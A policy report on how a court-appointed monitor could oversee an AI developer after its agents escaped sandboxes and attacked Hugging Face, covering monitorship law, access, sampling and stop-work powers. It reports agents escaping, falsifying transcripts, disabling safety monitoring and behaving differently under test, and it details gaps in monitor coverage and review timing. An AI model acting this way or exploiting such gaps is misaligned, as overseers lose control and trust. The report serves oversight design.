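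The appeals court's more important decision came earlier, in February 2014, when it declined to suspend the monitorship, but only because the plaintiffs accepted a narrow reading of the order. Under that reading, Bromwich could assess whether Apple's compliance programme was appropriate and how the company explained it to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. He could demand only documents and interviews relevant to the programme.

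A similar reading would badly weaken a monitor at OpenAI. The monitor could confirm that the company has a rule about pausing work after severe alerts and that staff have learned it, but could not check whether they follow it. California would need to ensure that any order expressly allows the monitor to check this.

Apple shared the blame for the hostility. Jesse Furman, one of the appeal judges, wrote separately that Apple had largely ignored the quick process the order gave it for resolving disputes. The company had ten days to raise an objection with the plaintiffs and could then go to the trial judge, but it waited almost two months to complain to her about the hourly rate. When Apple raised its complaint about the lawyers, she confirmed that employees could have counsel present at interviews.

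The monitorship ended on time in October 2015. Cote (2015), in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*, notes that Bromwich delivered his fourth report on 5 October. The Justice Department advised against an extension because Apple now had a meaningful compliance programme, although it acknowledged the company's difficult relationship with the monitor. The case suggests that a monitor can finish the job without the company's goodwill, but Bromwich's part in the improvement is hard to judge because the court had ordered Apple to create the programme anyway.

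### What a monitor and a company owe each other

All of Bromwich's earlier monitorships had come from settlements, and he expected Apple to welcome him as the earlier companies had. Legal scholars have struggled to define what a company and its monitor owe each other.

*The Corporate Monitor* (Khanna and Dickinson, 2007) examines how much power monitors gained as American authorities came to rely on them. Some monitors only watched and advised, while others influenced how a company was run. In 2006, for example, the board of the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb dismissed its chief executive on the monitor's recommendation. The paper also considers when a monitor is worth having and what obligations should accompany its powers. The question of obligations would be pressing for an AI monitor with stop authority, because a mistaken halt could cost the developer a great deal and the order would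 have to specify whether anyone was liable.

Veronica Root's *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (2014) compares the relationship between a monitor and a monitored company with that between a lawyer and a client. Like a client, the company pays for an expert and receives advice, but it cannot control what the monitor reports or count on the confidentiality a lawyer would provide. Employees who understand this may tell the monitor very little, while others may say things they later regret because they mistake the monitor for the company's adviser.

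Root (2016) argued in *Modern-Day Monitorships* that no single set of rules suits every monitorship. A court imposed Apple's monitorship over the company's objection, while other organisations have agreed to monitors or hired them to restore public trust. The Apple case supports her argument, because Bromwich's informal approach to directors might have seemed normal if the company had agreed to the monitorship. For the same reason, a court should be wary of copying the terms of OpenAI's voluntary assessments. A list of approved interviewees may be tolerable in a pilot, but under a court order it would let the company choose who gives evidence about its conduct.

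### How the Justice Department uses monitors

The Justice Department wrote its first general rules on monitors after a dispute over pay. John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, was to receive between $28 million and $52 million for an 18-month monitorship, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors* (2008). The department responded with a memorandum of nine principles, Morford's *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (2008), and told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's likely benefits against the cost and the effect on the business. Prosecutors also had to choose on merit from at least three candidates and avoid conflicts of interest, according to *DOJ Issues Guidelines on Corporate Monitors* by POGO, a group that watches for government misconduct.

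Later administrations kept this framework but changed how readily prosecutors used it. In 2018 the department's Criminal Division discouraged monitors unless the need was clear. By 2023 its policy had no presumption for or against monitors and listed ten factors to consider, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*.

The division became more sceptical again in May 2025. Its head, Matthew Galeotti, said that "the value monitors add is often outweighed by the costs they impose", according to Subject to Inquiry's *DOJ Signals Shift in White Collar Enforcement* (2025). The rules he issued are in Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025). Prosecutors must consider four things:

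- whether the company might repeat a crime that significantly harms American interests;
- whether a regulator already provides enough oversight;
- how good the company's compliance programme and culture are by the time the case is resolved;
- whether the company has tested its controls and can keep testing them.

The DNS escape and the lack of close regulatory supervision of AI testing both favour a monitor for OpenAI. But under the policy, prosecutors should also consider whether outside experts the company has hired voluntarily make a monitor unnecessary. OpenAI could point to its four embedded assessors, but prosecutors would need to check what those assessors are allowed to examine before giving the company credit for them.

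If prosecutors want a monitor, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one to a committee that includes an ethics official. The head of the Criminal Division reviews the choice, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve it. The parties aim to finish within 60 business days of signing the agreement, or about 12 weeks, which is a long time in AI development. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped again about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

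The 2025 policy controls costs more tightly than the order against Apple did. Each agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job and a new estimate before each phase, and cannot exceed an approved estimate without written permission. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year. Under these rules, the argument over Bromwich's fees would have come up before he started work. But prosecutors could also restrict an inquiry by refusing to approve more spending, so an AI monitor whose checks uncovered a new problem would need a quick way to get a larger budget approved.

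Prosecutors have since made little use of monitors. Tonolli's *Takeaways From The DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year In Review* (2026) reports that none of the 12 corporate resolutions the department's Fraud Section reached in 2025 included one. Prosecutors also ended some existing monitorships early, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025).

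On 10 March 2026 the department adopted a policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Under the policy, a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage will not get a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* adds that the same applies to a "near miss", where the company cooperates but its report does not qualify as self-disclosure. OpenAI might count as a near miss, since Hugging Face went to law enforcement before OpenAI understood what had happened.

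The latest change gives government lawyers more of the checking. A directive of 1 October 2026 applies to the department's new fraud division, which has absorbed much of the old Fraud Section. It makes an in-house team chiefly responsible for checking whether companies keep their agreements, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. Government lawyers have no client to please, but few could tell whether a sandbox was secure, so they would still need outside technical help in an AI case.

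None of these policies binds a state attorney general or a judge. California could copy the useful parts, such as the budget rules, without adopting the department's reluctance to appoint monitors.

### The conflict over pay

The monitored company almost always pays, which is fair because its conduct created the need. But a monitor who wants more work from the company, or from others like it, may go easy on it. Facebook's favourable early privacy assessments are a warning of this, although the assessor's method was also to blame. Hourly pay instead tempts a monitor to find reasons to stay longer, as Apple suspected Bromwich of doing.

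The Justice Department deals with the first danger by separating the monitor from the company. Under the 2025 policy, the company must promise not to hire or affiliate with the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship, down from three under the 2023 policy. Candidates must certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no relationship with it.

Applied strictly, that rule would exclude all four of OpenAI's assessors, who know more about its systems than almost any other outsiders. Accenture's business with Anthropic would also exclude it from monitoring Anthropic. But the policy allows departures from the normal selection process, and a court could write its own rule. That rule could reasonably accept a nonprofit that once evaluated OpenAI's models without payment, while excluding anyone who sells services to OpenAI.

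A ban on working for one company also leaves the monitor free to seek work from that company's competitors. A law firm that upsets one client has thousands of other possible clients, but an AI evaluator has perhaps half a dozen large developers to work with, and a harsh report on OpenAI might make the others reluctant to give it access. Breaking the financial link requires changing who selects and pays the monitor.

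*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a new way to select and pay pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

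Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants' average emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest people.

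The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. It cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers made several at once. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator could punish or even close them. A truthful report on an AI developer would have less effect if nobody had the power to act on it.

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. OpenAI could pay a court or state agency, which would hire the monitor and approve its bills. OpenAI would still bear the cost but have no say in whether the monitor got paid. The money would also have to cover computing, or the monitor would depend on OpenAI for it, as METR did.

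Back-checks would work for facts that a second team can test. The second team could repeat an attempt to escape from a sandbox, or check a random sample of severe alerts to see whether staff had paused the activity in time. Back-checks would work less well for explaining why agents attacked Hugging Face, because two careful teams could interpret the same transcripts differently. Their disagreement would still be useful to a judge, who would otherwise see only one interpretation.

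Random assignment would be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to transfer. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to draw from, but few organisations can examine a frontier model, and the most experienced already work with the developers. A lottery among four or five candidates could easily produce a monitor with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills. For now, a court would do better to select a lead monitor openly, then build a team from university researchers, security firms and government institutes. Random selection could start with the back-checkers, because their tasks are narrower and don't require knowledge of the whole company.

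## What a monitor needs to see and how it checks

Even an independent, well-paid monitor can reach the wrong conclusion if the company hands over only part of the evidence. Different questions about a loss-of-control incident require different evidence, so a mandate should base its access clause on what the monitor has to find out.

| Access | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
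| Published documents | What does the company say happened, and what has it promised? | Is the account complete? |
| Queries to the model | Does the model still behave this way in a similar situation? | How often does it happen in real use, and why? |
| Model internals and checkpoints | What information does the model register, and when did the behaviour appear? | What in the training caused it? |
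| Training code and data | Did training reward the behaviour? | What did the agents do during the incident? |
| Agent transcripts and security logs | What did the agents do, in what order, and what did they reach? | Why did staff not stop them? |
| Internal messages | Who knew what, and when? | What did people know but never write down? |
| Staff interviews | Why did people decide as they did? | Are their recollections accurate? |

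### Documents and queries

Published documents can describe an attack accurately and still leave its cause unknown. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described the attack. But outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these two faults would need different repairs.

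A monitor that can send the model new prompts can also test how it responds to changed circumstances. Logs can't show this because they record only what happened. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's later review found that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had started, even when the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

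Queries alone are not enough, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an outsider can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the tester has to guess which ones matter. No finite set of tests can rule out a failure it didn't trigger. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. Querying one copy of a model at a time would be a poor way to study the Hugging Face attack, which arose among hundreds of agents.

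Some companies have resisted deeper access. According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google may have been right about a finished product's performance, but a monitor trying to find out whether agents can leave a sandbox will want to read the sandbox's code.

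*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that outsiders can easily repeat queries and that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a reason to doubt the second claim for recent models, which may recognise a test and change their behaviour. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. A monitor therefore cannot assume that models always behave better in tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

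### The model's internals and training

White-box access gives a tester the model's weights and activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The tester can search for inputs that cause failures much more efficiently, or train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability resurfaces. The tester can also check whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Casper and colleagues imagine a chatbot suspected of telling users what they want to hear about politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against the suspicion than sample conversations.

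A monitor could use the same methods to test whether OpenAI's models distinguish a test target from a real company's server. If they do not, telling them to leave real servers alone will achieve little. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that stands to gain from wider access, but this does not change the limits of querying.

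A monitor can find roughly when a behaviour appeared by running the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It can then look at what the developer changed around that time, which requires access to the training code and data. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data to count how often similar incidents occurred there. For a deeper inquiry, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the data and study how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation comes closest to proving a cause, but retraining a frontier model is so expensive that a monitor would probably have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training.

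Even complete access may not reveal what caused a failure. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI, with all its own records, could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

The training code also affects how far a monitor can trust the transcripts. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. If a developer has trained a model this way, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

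### Transcripts, messages and interviews

Transcripts and security logs are the closest record of the incident itself. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep all inputs and outputs of each component of an agent, with times and identifiers. They also recommend keeping details of the tools the agent used, including how it gained access to them and what errors occurred. In July the critical tool was Artifactory. A monitor with only the agents' transcripts might see an odd request to Artifactory without learning why the request worked.

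Developers have to keep the records until the monitor arrives. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They note that Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which would be much too short for a developer's own tests. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered an incident that had happened in January. A plaintiff should therefore ask the court at the start of a case to order the developer to preserve its logs, because the decision whether to appoint a monitor comes much later.

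A monitor also needs the company's internal messages, because logs of what agents did don't show why people failed to act. Messages are often better evidence than later recollections because the people writing them did not know how events would turn out. But staff also make decisions in meetings and calls, and people who expect a lawsuit tend to write less down.

Interviews can fill some of those gaps, especially if the monitor reads the messages first and asks about the contradictions. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. Messages might contain that advice, but only the people involved could explain the reason for it. The right fix would depend on whether they thought the scanning was harmless, believed they lacked the authority to stop it, or feared delaying the work.

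Few monitors will get all of this access, so a report should state what evidence its conclusions rest on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. A favourable finding deserves more confidence at a higher level. In an incident inquiry, however, access may be excellent for one question and poor for another. METR, for example, had the agents' original chains of thought but could not run the research model. A monitor investigating an incident would therefore do better to give a level of confidence for each finding than a single level for the whole inquiry.

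### How much people can read

Full access produces more material than a small team can read. The agents' message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Assuming 30 seconds for each, which is quick for technical text, one person would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days. METR and Redwood had three people on site for six days, or at most 18 person-days. To finish in that time, each would have had to read a message or file about every seven seconds.

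The transcripts would have taken far longer. Many ran to several million tokens, so an average of one million is plausible. That is about 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At that average, one person would need 65,000 hours to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. A larger team could read all the messages but not all the transcripts, so a monitor has to choose what to read.

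### How many transcripts to sample

Suppose an event, such as an agent reaching the live internet, appears in a proportion *p* of all transcripts. The chance that one randomly chosen transcript does not contain it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of *n* transcripts contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one event, the monitor needs to read about 3/*p* transcripts, which reduces the chance of seeing none to 5 per cent.

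If the event appears in 1 in 10,000 transcripts, the monitor needs a sample of about 30,000. If reviewers recognise only half the cases they read, the sample has to double to 60,000.

This calculation assumes that the logs are complete and that the monitor draws transcripts at random from all of them. If a run's logs are missing, a larger sample won't reveal problems in that run. If the monitor saves effort by picking 10 training runs out of 100 at random and reading only those, it has a 90 per cent chance of missing a problem confined to one run, even if it reads every transcript in the 10.

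A monitor that finds no incidents in a random sample also cannot rule out rare ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents. If a monitor had read 30,000 of those transcripts at random and found no incidents, it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1 in 10,000, which would still allow for up to about 48,000 incidents. If each of the four incidents occupied a single transcript, a monitor would have had to read more than half the transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one.

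Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare, serious incidents. A monitor also needs risk-based sampling, looking hardest where problems are most likely. At OpenAI, it could screen every run in which staff had switched off safeguards, every run that triggered a severe alert, and every attempt at the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. A random sample of the remaining transcripts would test whether the monitor had judged the risks correctly. The monitor would have to report the two results separately, because the rate of problems in the riskiest runs does not represent the overall rate.

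### Checking that the records are complete

A company can leave out important records without meaning to. Anthropic's first search used AI agents to review about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered another set with internet access that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts only after that discovery.

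Moon reported in *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (2026) that agents had also interfered with the developer's own monitoring, so an external monitor cannot assume that the company's logs are complete.

The best protection is a second copy of the logs that neither the agents nor the staff running the tests can alter. The computer hosting a sandbox, the network equipment and the cloud provider can each record activity separately and send their records to storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If a transcript contains a harmless command and the host computer recorded a different one, the monitor knows the transcript is false. This comparison could also help explain why METR found successful falsifications in the July transcripts while OpenAI said the logs available to its own systems were unaltered.

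A company that does not want to hand over all its logs can send the monitor a daily hash, a short code calculated from the files. Changing even one character in a log produces a different code, so the monitor can later confirm that nobody has edited the logs since that day. The monitor cannot tell from the hash whether the logs were complete when the hash was made.

People outside the company sometimes have useful records too. The Associated Press reports that Transluce found signs of failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link it to the company. A monitor with OpenAI's network logs could look for matching connections on those dates.

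A monitor can find unlogged activity by comparing total computing use with recorded runs. Cloud bills and data-centre records provide a total that does not depend on researchers reporting their own work. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If recorded runs, maintenance and idle time add up to 7.1 million, the monitor should ask what used the other 100,000, which is enough to keep about 140 chips busy all month. The method works better for training than for testing, because a short test may use too little computing to stand out from ordinary accounting errors.

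Staff may also know about a run or a warning that does not appear in the records. They need a way to contact the monitor that does not pass through the company's systems or lawyers, such as a phone line and encrypted mailbox that the monitor controls. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or particular colleagues. That list does not include a court-appointed monitor, so the order should extend the protection to reports made to the monitor.

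The monitor should treat an employee's tip as a reason to look further, since the employee may be mistaken or have a grievance. It should include any document the tip mentions in a wider request, because managers might guess who had spoken if it asked for that document alone.

### Checking the reviewers

With millions of transcripts to review, AI models will have to do most of the first reading, as they did for METR. The monitor needs to know how often the AI reviewer is wrong. It can find out by adding known misconduct to some transcripts and counting how many of them the reviewer catches. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags.

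The share of seeded cases the reviewer catches helps set the sample size. If it catches 50 of 100, the monitor needs roughly twice as many transcripts as it would with a perfect reviewer. Even a reviewer that catches all 30 cases in a small test could still be missing up to about a tenth of such cases.

Seeded cases also have to be convincing. OpenAI notes that more capable models are better at spotting artificial data, and a reviewer that recognises a planted case may treat it with unusual care. The monitor should therefore adapt real transcripts and keep the company from learning which ones. Even good seeded cases test only the kinds of misconduct the monitor has thought of.

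Human spot checks can catch some of the AI reviewer's mistakes. People should read the original text of a random sample of transcripts, including ones the AI cleared, and judge each one before seeing the AI's result. If they read only the transcripts it flagged, they would find its false alarms but none of the cases it missed.

The first stage of Anthropic's wider search looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search could miss agents exchanging information through processor timing, because they would need no web address. It did find the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but Anthropic had designed it to find incidents of that kind.

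### Testing OpenAI's replay of the July attack

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning patterns in a model's activations. An AI reviewer then reads an agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent examines the full history. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

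OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent validation of this claim. It is plausible, partly because almost any working monitor would have improved on the July safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its misalignment monitors were not running during those evaluations.

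A monitor could begin by asking which event OpenAI counted as the escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, at least 48 hours later. An alert 30 minutes after the agents reached the internet should have come nearly two days before the break-in began. OpenAI may have measured from a later event, or may have chosen a cautious figure. It also says that staff would have had time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services", which would be hard to reconcile with an alert that came after the agents were already on the internet.

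The monitor should examine the system's version history to find out whether OpenAI had adjusted the system to catch this particular attack. It should then run the final version on incidents that the designers did not use. These might include the message-board activity in late May, the network scanning on 27 June, or the agents' attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI's programme already includes simulated attacks, but a monitor would choose the cases itself. It would also need some live exercises, because agents in a recording cannot change their behaviour to avoid detection.

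The DNS escape in September is better evidence than the replay because the system was running live. The Tribune reports that the system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But one detection does not show how often the system catches escapes, since any it missed might never have come to light. The alert also came after the model had reached the internet, so it could only limit the damage.

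The timing of the checks could also affect the result. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the AI reviewer checks frontier training runs at the end of each turn, when an agent finishes a stretch of work and hands back control, and whenever an agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Until then, an agent that works for three hours in one turn could go unreviewed for much of that time. The monitor should repeat the replay with longer turns to see whether the alert still comes in time.

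Frontier training runs go straight to the AI reviewer, but some other traffic passes through the activation probes first. OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of what the probes do not flag. If the probes could not detect a certain kind of misconduct, it would have to occur about 59 times for the reviewer to have a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one case.

Coverage is easier to verify. According to The Tribune, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and for any model that matches or exceeds it. For other models that it considers more capable than the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads, but not all. OpenAI's August rule on tool use applies to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol falls between Astra and GPT-5.5 Thinking, some of the work the rule covers may go unmonitored. The monitor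 could check for gaps by comparing computing records with the list of monitored runs.

An early alert is useful only if staff notice it and act. The monitor should mix the July recording with a normal week's traffic and count every alert of the same severity. Under OpenAI's rule, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false before they must pause the activity. If the system produced 100 such alerts a day, checking them could take up to 50 hours of staff time, and staff would be tempted to dismiss them. The replay did not test how staff respond. The monitor could test this in an unannounced drill by planting a realistic severe alert and timing how long staff take to pause the run.

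## Reports, deadlines and the power to stop work

Finding a fault achieves little unless the company has to fix it. For example, a monitor at OpenAI might discover that a severe alert went unanswered for three hours, although staff should have paused the activity after 30 minutes.

### From finding to repair

The monitor first tells the company in writing what it found and which records it relied on. The company then gets a short time, perhaps five working days, to correct any factual errors. For example, it might produce a message showing that an engineer established within 20 minutes that the alarm was false, then forgot to close the alert. If the company has no such evidence, the monitor sends the finding to the appointing authority with the company's reply and a deadline for the repair. After the deadline the monitor repeats the test, for example with an unannounced drill. If the company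 fails again, the appointing authority can set a final deadline, start contempt proceedings if there is a court order, or seek a ban on the activity until the repair works.

The company may propose corrections and ask for redactions, but the monitor should decide the final text. In 2014, PwC, the firm that had assessed Facebook's privacy controls, paid New York's financial regulator $25 million over a report on a Japanese bank's dealings with countries under sanctions. In a draft, PwC acknowledged that it would have investigated differently if it had known that bank staff had instructions to strip revealing details from payment messages. After the bank objected, the final version said the instructions had not affected the completeness of the data. The plaintiff should not edit drafts either, because it has an interest in the outcome of the case. The monitor could keep every draft and record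 who asked for each change, so that a judge can inspect them.

The monitor also needs a log of what the company refused to provide. Without one, a judge cannot tell whether the monitor searched and found nothing or never got to search. Each entry would give the date, the item, the person who refused it, the reason, and the conclusion weakened by the refusal. A late answer should count as a refusal until it arrives. If the company says a record does not exist, a named employee should sign a statement to that effect.

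### Three kinds of report

An urgent notice warns the appointing authority of a danger that cannot wait. It can be a page long and should go to the authority and the company at the same time, within hours. Because the company has no chance to correct it first, some notices will be wrong, and the monitor should withdraw those promptly. State incident-reporting laws cannot replace these notices, because they rely on the company to recognise and report the incident.

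A periodic progress report covers each promised repair. It lists which ones the company has finished, how the monitor tested them and which are late. It also includes the log of refusals.

A final certification states that the company has completed the repairs and that they have worked for a given period. The monitor should certify only what it has checked. For example, it could certify that OpenAI's staff responded in time to all 40 drills between March and August, but nobody could certify that OpenAI's testing is safe.

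### A reporting schedule for a resumed training run

Quarterly reports suit slow repairs such as rebuilding a network or reorganising a safety team, where little changes from week to week and writing more reports would take time away from checking. They are too infrequent for AI training. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on 8 July 2026. On 1 October, 85 days later, the company resumed training after the agents' second escape. A single quarterly report could have covered the attack, both pauses and both restarts.

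A problem that the monitor's regular checks would catch can last, at most, for about the interval between reports plus the time needed to write the report and make the repair. With quarterly reports, a month for writing and a month for repairs, that is about 150 days, so a six-week training run could finish long before the repair. With weekly reports, two days for writing and five for repairs, the maximum is about 14 days.

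A schedule for a resumed run could therefore start with frequent reports and space them out if the run goes well.

| When | What the monitor reports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restart | Whether the company has met each restart condition | The appointing authority needs evidence before it allows the run |
| First week | Daily note on alerts, pauses and network connections | Some faults appear only under the real workload |
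| Weeks two to six | Weekly progress report | Problems should last no more than about two weeks |
| After four weeks without a confirmed severe alert | Report every two weeks | The monitor can spend more time on deeper checks |
| Before any change to tools, network access or monitoring | Whether the restart conditions still hold | The change may undo an earlier repair |
| After a severe alert that staff cannot dismiss | Urgent notice within 24 hours | Waiting for the next regular report could allow harm |
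| Within two weeks of the run's end | Full account of the run | The company can correct faults before the next one |

The company would have to tell the monitor about severe alerts quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so OpenAI could notify the monitor within about an hour. The monitor would then have most of the day to check the logs.

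### How much power the monitor should have

A monitor's power over the company can range from giving advice to halting its work.

| Power | What the company has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Listen | It can ignore the advice |
| Report publicly | Face questions from customers, investors and lawmakers | Secrecy may limit what the public learns |
| Require a response | Make the repair or explain in writing why not | A poor explanation may satisfy the rule |
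| Stop work | Halt the activity until it meets a condition | A mistake is expensive |

Requiring a response can work well even when the external monitor cannot order a change. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can only make recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department. An AI developer could be given a week to reply to its monitor's recommendations.

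The argument for giving a monitor the power to stop work is that harm may occur before a court can hold a hearing. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face three days after they reached the internet. A judge can issue an emergency order within a day or so, but only after lawyers have prepared papers and explained the technical failure.

A human monitor may also be too slow to order the initial halt, so it should be automatic or come from staff on duty. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A monitor could test this system regularly. The monitor's judgement would be more useful when the company wants to restart after a halt.

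The power to stop work has drawbacks. The monitor may be wrong, and if it halts a run that uses 100,000 chips, each renting for $2 an hour, every idle day wastes $4.8 million. Halting the wrong system could also increase the danger. OpenAI's safety monitoring relies on AI models, so shutting down every model at once would also stop the ones used for monitoring.

Liability is another difficulty. American courts often protect people from lawsuits over work they do on a judge's orders, but a monitor appointed under a private settlement could not count on the same protection. A monitor that has to approve every run also becomes a kind of manager. It would end up assessing decisions it had helped to make, and the company could blame it for accidents as well as delays.

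Most of these problems are smaller if a judge or regulator holds the power to stop work and acts on the monitor's evidence. The order could list events that require the company to pause at once, such as an agent reaching the live internet. The monitor would confirm the event, and the run would stay paused until the judge allowed it to resume. For dangers not on the list, the order could let the monitor halt a single run for 72 hours, after which the halt would end unless the judge extended it. At the rates above, a mistaken halt would cost about $14 million, which OpenAI could afford.

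California already uses a narrow stop-work power in power plant construction. When a company builds a plant under a state energy commission licence, it typically has to pay for a biologist whom the commission approves. The biologist can halt work in any area where it would cause unauthorised harm to wildlife or habitat, and must notify the commission. The biologist has no say in how the company builds the rest of the plant.

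### The supervised restart at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a good model for keeping an activity stopped until outsiders have checked the repairs. In 2001 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactors, and it wanted the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its next refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on a shutdown by 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that the NRC had compromised largely to save the company money.

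In early March, workers repairing a nozzle discovered a large cavity in the lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the NRC and the industry had spent almost a decade trying to understand and prevent the underlying corrosion.

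The plant was already shut, so the NRC only had to decide when it could reopen. According to the Federal Register (2004), a letter of 13 March recorded FirstEnergy's agreement that it needed the NRC's approval to reopen, and listed actions it had to take first. In late April the NRC created a special oversight panel, which coordinated the agency's inspections and worked through a restart checklist. Closer monitoring began on 3 May.

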